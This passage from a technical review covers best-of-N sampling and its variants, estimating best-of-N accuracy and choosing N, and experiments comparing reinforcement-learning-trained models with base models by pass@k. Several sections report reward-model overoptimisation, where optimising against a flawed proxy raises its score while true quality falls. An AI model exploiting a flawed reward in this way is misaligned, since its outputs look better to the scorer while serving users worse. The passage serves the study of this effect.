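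Voting did much worse on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a difficult 2024 American mathematics competition. With one submission, it solved 11 problems, while best-of-N solved 16 and Best-of-Majority solved 15 to 17, depending on the threshold. In theory, voting fails when the right answer is not the most common one, which is more likely on hard problems.

The harm from a high threshold at larger k was clearest here. At a threshold of 0.015, Best-of-Majority solved 18 problems with either two or ten submissions, while best-of-N solved 22 with ten. The effect was milder on GSM8K, where at the same threshold Best-of-Majority led best-of-N by 86.2% to 83.6% with one submission but trailed by 91.2% to 93.3% with ten.

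Di and colleagues also increased N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, with one, three and five submissions. Best-of-N tended to get worse, even with a specialised reward model, and voting stayed low. Best-of-Majority beat both from N = 200 onwards and did not fall much as N grew. This is the most direct test of the claim that Best-of-Majority tolerates large pools, but each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small changes are weak evidence. The threshold was 0.015 at N = 100 and 0.005 for larger pools, so an answer had to appear at least twice to be kept at N = 100 or 200, and at least 11 times at N = 2,000.

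The results were similar with a weaker, general-purpose reward model. With a smaller base model, Best-of-Majority matched best-of-N on GSM8K and beat it on the other two sets.

### Soft and adaptive selection

Open-ended prompts have no known solution, so experiments on them use a second evaluator's scores as the true reward. If that evaluator shares a bias with the reward model, for example toward long answers, the experiment will count the effect of that bias as higher quality.

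Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on prompts that try to provoke harmful answers, with a language model as the judge. They used ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) as the strong reward model and Beaver (7 billion) as the weak one. With Beaver, the judged quality fell at large N, and soft selection reduced the fall. Since the two models are about the same size, size alone is a poor guide to how cautiously to use a reward model.

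Hsu and colleagues compared best-of-N, soft best-of-N, pessimism and Best-of-Tails on the same pools of sampled answers. They used the same three sets of questions and four reward models as Huang and colleagues, with 4,096 answers per prompt and N up to 1,024. Best-of-N and its soft version typically improved and then got worse as N grew, while pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails, which sets its degree of caution for each prompt, generally reached a higher peak than pessimism without getting worse at larger N.

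Its advantage varied with the models. It beat all the other rules on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM. It did about as well as best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM, and about as well as pessimism on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM. Matching the better fixed rule is still useful, because a developer may not know in advance which rule that is.

The same pattern appeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, where another reward model, trained on human preferences, provided the true reward. The comparison therefore covers graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong tasks.

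Pessimism may level off early partly because of how Hsu and colleagues define it. Their formula weights each answer in proportion to its score and leaves out the threshold λ. Without λ, β divides every weight by the same number, so changing it does not affect the selection. If the experiments used this formula, they tested a much cruder rule than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

These comparisons of pessimism use small base models and small reward models, all from 2024 or earlier. Stronger reward models removed most of the advantage of pessimism in the experiments, so pessimism may matter less with current ones. But this is uncertain, because best-of-N's performance fell on AIME24 even with a newer base model and a specialised scorer.

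### Estimating accuracy and choosing N

The reward model's scores cannot be used to choose the best N, because adding answers to a pool never lowers its highest score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. For all three base models, the score of the selected answer rose with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

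If someone has checked every answer in a pool, that one pool gives an estimate for every N up to its size. Suppose it contains m answers with different scores, and number them from the lowest score to the highest. Answer j wins a random subset of size N if the subset consists of that answer and N − 1 lower-scoring ones, so

probability that answer j wins = C(j−1, N−1)/C(m, N)

Adding these probabilities over the correct answers gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-N accuracy, the counterpart of the pass@k estimator. If the two correct answers in the earlier pool of 10 have the second- and third-highest scores, then for N = 3 they have the highest score in 28 and 21 of the 120 possible subsets, respectively. The estimate is therefore 41%, compared with 53% for pass@3. It rises from 20% at N = 1 to 43% at N = 4, then falls to zero at N = 10, where the top-scoring wrong answer is always selected.

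Checking every answer is expensive when people have to do it. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one judged answer per prompt, such as user feedback that a company has already logged. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a program on the logged data to predict the quality of an answer.
2. For each logged prompt, draw a pool of new answers and average the predicted quality of the winner over all subsets of size N.
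3. Correct this average with the logged answer. The correction is the difference between its actual and predicted quality, multiplied by the factor by which best-of-N changes that answer's probability.

This is roughly the factor N · u^(N−1) from the exact calculations, which depends only on the answer's rank u. The pool provides an estimate of that rank, so the method works with commercial models whose answer probabilities are unavailable. The final estimate is right on average even if the predictions in the first step are poor.

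Large values of N remain hard to evaluate because the factor is then close to zero for most logged answers and very large for a few, so those few prompts determine most of the correction. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 logged answers are equivalent to about 121 equally weighted ones at N = 16 and 31 at N = 64. Good predictions reduce the noise from this uneven weighting because they leave less to correct.

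Choosing the N with the highest estimate risks picking one whose estimate is high by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore also offer a cautious rule. For each N, it computes a lower confidence limit on the improvement over the base model, adjusted for comparing many values, and picks the N with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it uses N = 1. With enough logged data, this choice is very unlikely to be worse than the base model. They report accurate estimates and effective choices of N on both synthetic data and GSM8K.

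This method still sets one N for all prompts, although the best N in the running example changed with the frequency of the flawed answer. Hsu and colleagues suggest using the pattern of high scores to decide when to stop sampling for each prompt, but leave this to future work.

Liu and colleagues tested a form of early stopping with their exponential-noise version of soft best-of-N. A small model proposed candidates for each step of a solution, and a larger model helped select among them. Sampling could stop as soon as a candidate met the acceptance condition, without changing the distribution of the selected answers. This reduced estimated computation by 14–39% with Qwen2.5-Math models and by up to 45% with Qwen3 models, compared with the same system using ordinary soft best-of-N, at similar accuracy.

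## Experiments comparing trained models with repeated sampling

Some experiments compare best-of-N with policy optimisation when both optimise against the same flawed reward model. Others compare a base model with a version of it trained on problems with checkable answers, giving both many attempts at each problem.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Measuring overoptimisation directly takes a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against a small reward model, either with best-of-N or by training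 the language model with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Larger reward models have a smaller b, which means less overoptimisation. By these formulas, best-of-N loses all its gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as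 d approaches zero.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to overoptimise. This is consistent with the result that the tilted policy achieves the best possible trade-off between score and divergence, because PPO only approximates that policy, and training can change a model in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the reward. The error in the KL formula for best-of-N cannot explain the difference, since it makes best-of-N look worse.

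Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look much more alike when the small reward model's score replaces KL divergence as the measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning at first gains less gold score for the same rise in the small model's score, but it peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-N. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. It also doesn't measure the computation a developer needs, because reaching 10 nats with best-of-N takes 60,000 answers per prompt, while a trained model needs one.

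Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, but it fits the theoretical finding that a KL penalty gives little protection against rare, large errors.

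*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and prove that with n comparisons

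gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL divergence, ln(1 + 2fn)))

where f is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum gives the bound on reward per nat from the exact calculations. The second is a limit set by the data. Once the KL divergence exceeds it, further optimisation cannot raise the bound. For best-of-N, whose divergence is about ln N − 1, the largest useful N therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

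Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain from best-of-N was nearly linear in √(ln n), where n is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a line in √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln n and 80.3% for one in √n. Because the first two fits are so close, the data firmly support only slow growth. If the √(ln n) rule continued to hold, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would require a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons.

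The same rule fitted the tilted policy, but Aouad and colleagues calculated that policy by reweighting 8,192 stored answers per prompt and did not train a language model. This fit is therefore little evidence about PPO. In both sets of experiments, the gold score comes from another reward model, so the experiments cannot detect any bias it shares with the smaller reward models.

### Checkable rewards and the pass@k crossover

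Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as whether a final answer matches the known answer or a program passes its tests. This largely removes overoptimisation as an explanation for any loss. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained this way can solve problems that their base models cannot. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model and compared pass@k.

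Their mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They also tested models for programming and for problems with images. The trained models were better at k = 1, and the base models typically caught up at a k in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two trained models with especially strong results on AIME24 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually overtook them.

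The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model find correct solutions more reliably but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

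In a separate experiment showing how the crossover develops during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a held-out set of olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and in MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
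|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss at k = 256 came later. The crossover was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six outperformed the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, though by at most six problems out of 500. On Omni-MATH, three of the six matched or slightly outperformed it.

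Reduced variety in the trained model's output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. A KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, but adding a small one during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

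A base model can overtake its trained version at large k even if training makes only a few problems unsolvable. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the base model solves 95 of them with probability 20% per attempt and the other five with probability 1%. Training raises the probability to 70% on the 95 easier problems but lowers it to zero on the other five. Pass@1 rises from 19% to 66.5%, but the base model takes the lead at k = 21, when both models solve nearly all of the easier problems. At k = 256, the base model reaches 99.6%, compared with 95% for the trained model.

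Training can raise the whole pass@k curve when it brings in outside information. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and it clearly outperformed the base model at every k.

### A much later crossover for graphics programs

On some tasks, the crossover takes far more samples. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs that draw a described scene. The reward was the similarity between the description and the drawing, measured by the image model SigLIP. They then compared versions of the model from several stages of training by the best score each achieved among N drawings. Later versions led at every N tested, but the lead shrank as N grew. Extrapolating the trend suggested that the early version would catch up at between one million and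 100 million samples.

This estimate is much rougher than a measured crossover because it extends a straight-line fit far beyond the data. The early version had also already received 30 steps of training, so the comparison is not with the original model. The scorer that ranked the drawings had also provided the training reward, but the drawings improved on other measures too. A separate judge model's average rating for composition rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

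The difference from mathematics is plausible because the base model was very poor at this task. Drawings also earn partial credit, so training can improve them in small steps, as in the earlier example of a five-step solution.

### Replications and rebuttals in 2026

The dispute continued through 2026, partly over measurement. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) counts a crossover as real only if, on the same prompts, the trained model is significantly ahead at one k and significantly behind at a larger one. It also warns that a tight limit on answer length can create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to ramble and so have more of their answers cut off. In one case the limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers.

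The measured benefit of training also depends on the prompt. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave the trained and untrained models the same prompt format and length limit. After 100 steps of training, pass@1 was 7.2 percentage points higher, while pass@256 on the harder problems stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value. With a prompt that suppressed the model's reasoning, training seemed to improve results at large k, but much of that gain came from restoring an answer style the base model could already produce with the right prompt.

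A small replication in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a crossover. Training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop amounts to one problem in 30, which is weak evidence by itself.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that training on mathematics can raise or lower the number of problems a model solves when it has 1,024 attempts at each. After training, a Qwen model solved 25 AIME 2024 problems, down from 27, but 25 AIME 2025 problems, up from 23. A Gemma model solved 18 AIME 2025 problems, down from 20. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Before training, the Qwen model had produced only three correct answers to one of the two AIME 2024 problems it no longer solved, and one to the other. If the true success rate is one in 1,024, a new set of 1,024 attempts will contain no correct answer 37% of the time. One of the gains is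 much less likely to be due to chance, with 24 correct answers after training and none before.

The totals also combine gains and losses. On 377 programming problems, the same Qwen model solved 238 before training on mathematics and code and 228 afterwards, losing 22 and gaining 12. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that, over the course of training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable. When training updates came only from problems on which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates from problems with higher success rates could lower it. These results contradict the claim that reinforcement learning never makes new problems solvable, but support the finding that standard training often makes more problems unsolvable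 than solvable.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training may converge on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare right one. With eight answers per problem, as in the GRPO experiment by Yue and colleagues, a solution with a 1% probability is missing from 92% of the groups of answers.

Others dispute how much the distinction between new abilities and more reliable old ones matters. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long argument falls exponentially with its length. If each of 20 steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole argument succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A model that improves this much can solve problems that were practically out of reach, without learning any new kind of step.

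Longer training might also change the result. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged reinforcement learning keeps the trained model ahead even at large k. Yue and colleagues found the opposite trend over 450 steps, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the difference. The training problems and the method probably matter too.

### Why a lead in pass@k needs a selector

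Yue and colleagues acknowledge that they do not use pass@k to measure practical usefulness. A user who wants one answer still needs a way to select it from the samples, and the base model's lead at large k comes from the problems where selection is hardest. At a success rate of 1%, 256 samples contain on average fewer than three correct answers.

The invented benchmark of 100 problems shows how good the selector has to be. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and some share of wrong ones, and the user receives a random accepted answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

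| Model | One answer, no checker | 256 answers, perfect checker | 256 answers, 1% of wrong answers accepted | 256 answers, 5% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.1 | 99.6 | 93.8 | 80.0 |
| Trained model | 66.5 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 93.0 |

If the checker accepts even one wrong answer in a hundred, the trained model does better than the base model, because the base model produces many more wrong answers that the checker could accept. The base model may keep its lead with a formal proof checker or a thorough set of software tests, but often will not with a learned reward model.

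### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

A developer can also train a model to give, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-N would select.

The formula for the best-of-N distribution makes the objective explicit. Without ties, best-of-N gives an answer y probability p(y) · N · u(y)^(N−1), where u(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score lower. Minimising the KL divergence of the trained model π from this distribution is the same as solving

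maximise (average of ln u(y) over answers from π) − KL(π‖p)/(N − 1)

This is ordinary KL-regularised policy optimisation with the logarithm of an answer's rank, u(y), as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1), which is 0.067 for N = 16. The trainer can estimate u(y) by sampling several answers from the base model and counting how many score lower than y. Like best-of-N, the objective depends only on the order of the scores.

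Several methods from 2024 work along these lines. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, summarise how they differ:

- BOND minimises the Jeffreys divergence from the best-of-N distribution, which combines the KL divergences in both directions.
- Variational best-of-N estimates the distribution of rewards and uses it to update the model.
- BoNBoN learns from the best and worst answers in each sample, with a loss related to that of DPO.

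A model trained to imitate best-of-N perfectly would match its win rate while generating only one answer, but it would also copy the mistakes that come from a flawed reward model. A developer who notices such mistakes can reduce N immediately when using best-of-N, but would need to train the imitating model further because the value of N is built into its weights.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

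The opposite approach accepts that users will draw several answers and trains the model to make the best of them as good as possible. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train directly for pass@k instead of pass@1. For each problem they sample n answers, and they replace the usual rewards of 1 and 0 with

reward for a right answer = k/n

reward for a wrong answer = (k/n) · (estimated chance that k − 1 of the other answers include a right one)

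When training for pass@k, a wrong answer has little effect on the reward if the rest of the set is likely to contain a right one, so the model can try unusual approaches. This objective also shifts effort towards hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a small increase in s raises pass@k by k · (1 − s)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, this factor is 7.5 at s = 1% and 0.06 at s = 50%, whereas training for pass@1 gives both problems the same weight.

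Walder and Karkhanis compared models trained for k = 8 with models trained for k = 1. On MATH, training Gemma2-9B for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised its pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Similarly, Llama3.1-8B's pass@16 rose from 56.8% to 61.9%, while its pass@1 fell from 51.2% to 48.6%. They report that changing k during training can improve both measures.

Bagirov and colleagues extend the idea to graded rewards. Their objective, max@k, is the average of the highest reward among k answers, and their reward is the share of software tests that a program passes. They also adapt the method to training that reuses each batch of answers for several updates. This requires a correction, because after the first update the answers no longer come from the current policy.

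Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was trained on programming problems from CodeContests. The table gives the average share of tests that a single program and the best of 128 programs passed on held-out problems.

| Model | One program | Best of 128 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.317 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.401 | 0.701 |
| Training for max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 |

Training for max@k kept most of the improvement for a single program and avoided the small loss with 128 programs. With that many, it raised the untrained model's score by less than one percentage point here, but from 0.619 to 0.710 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

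Such gains depend on the details of training, and an objective designed for repeated sampling does not guarantee them. Bagirov and colleagues also tested the estimator of Walder and Karkhanis, and the resulting model scored below the untrained one on all five benchmarks with 128 programs. The test was unfavourable to that estimator because it reused answers, whereas the estimator assumes fresh ones for every update.

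### Sampling on top of a trained model

In practice, developers combine training with repeated sampling. OpenAI's o1-ioi and the more recent Nemotron-Cascade 2 were both trained with reinforcement learning, then used to generate large pools of programs for contests.

The results of Yue and colleagues indicate that a perfect selector choosing among 256 answers would raise the base model's accuracy on MATH500 by 62 percentage points. After 150 steps of training, it would still add 23 points. Training thus provides much of the improvement that sampling would otherwise provide on these problems, but a good selector remains valuable.

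Training can also reduce the compute needed for each sample. In *Steepest Paths First*, the trained model's answers were 25% shorter than the base model's, so the same number of generated tokens would allow a third more attempts with the trained model.
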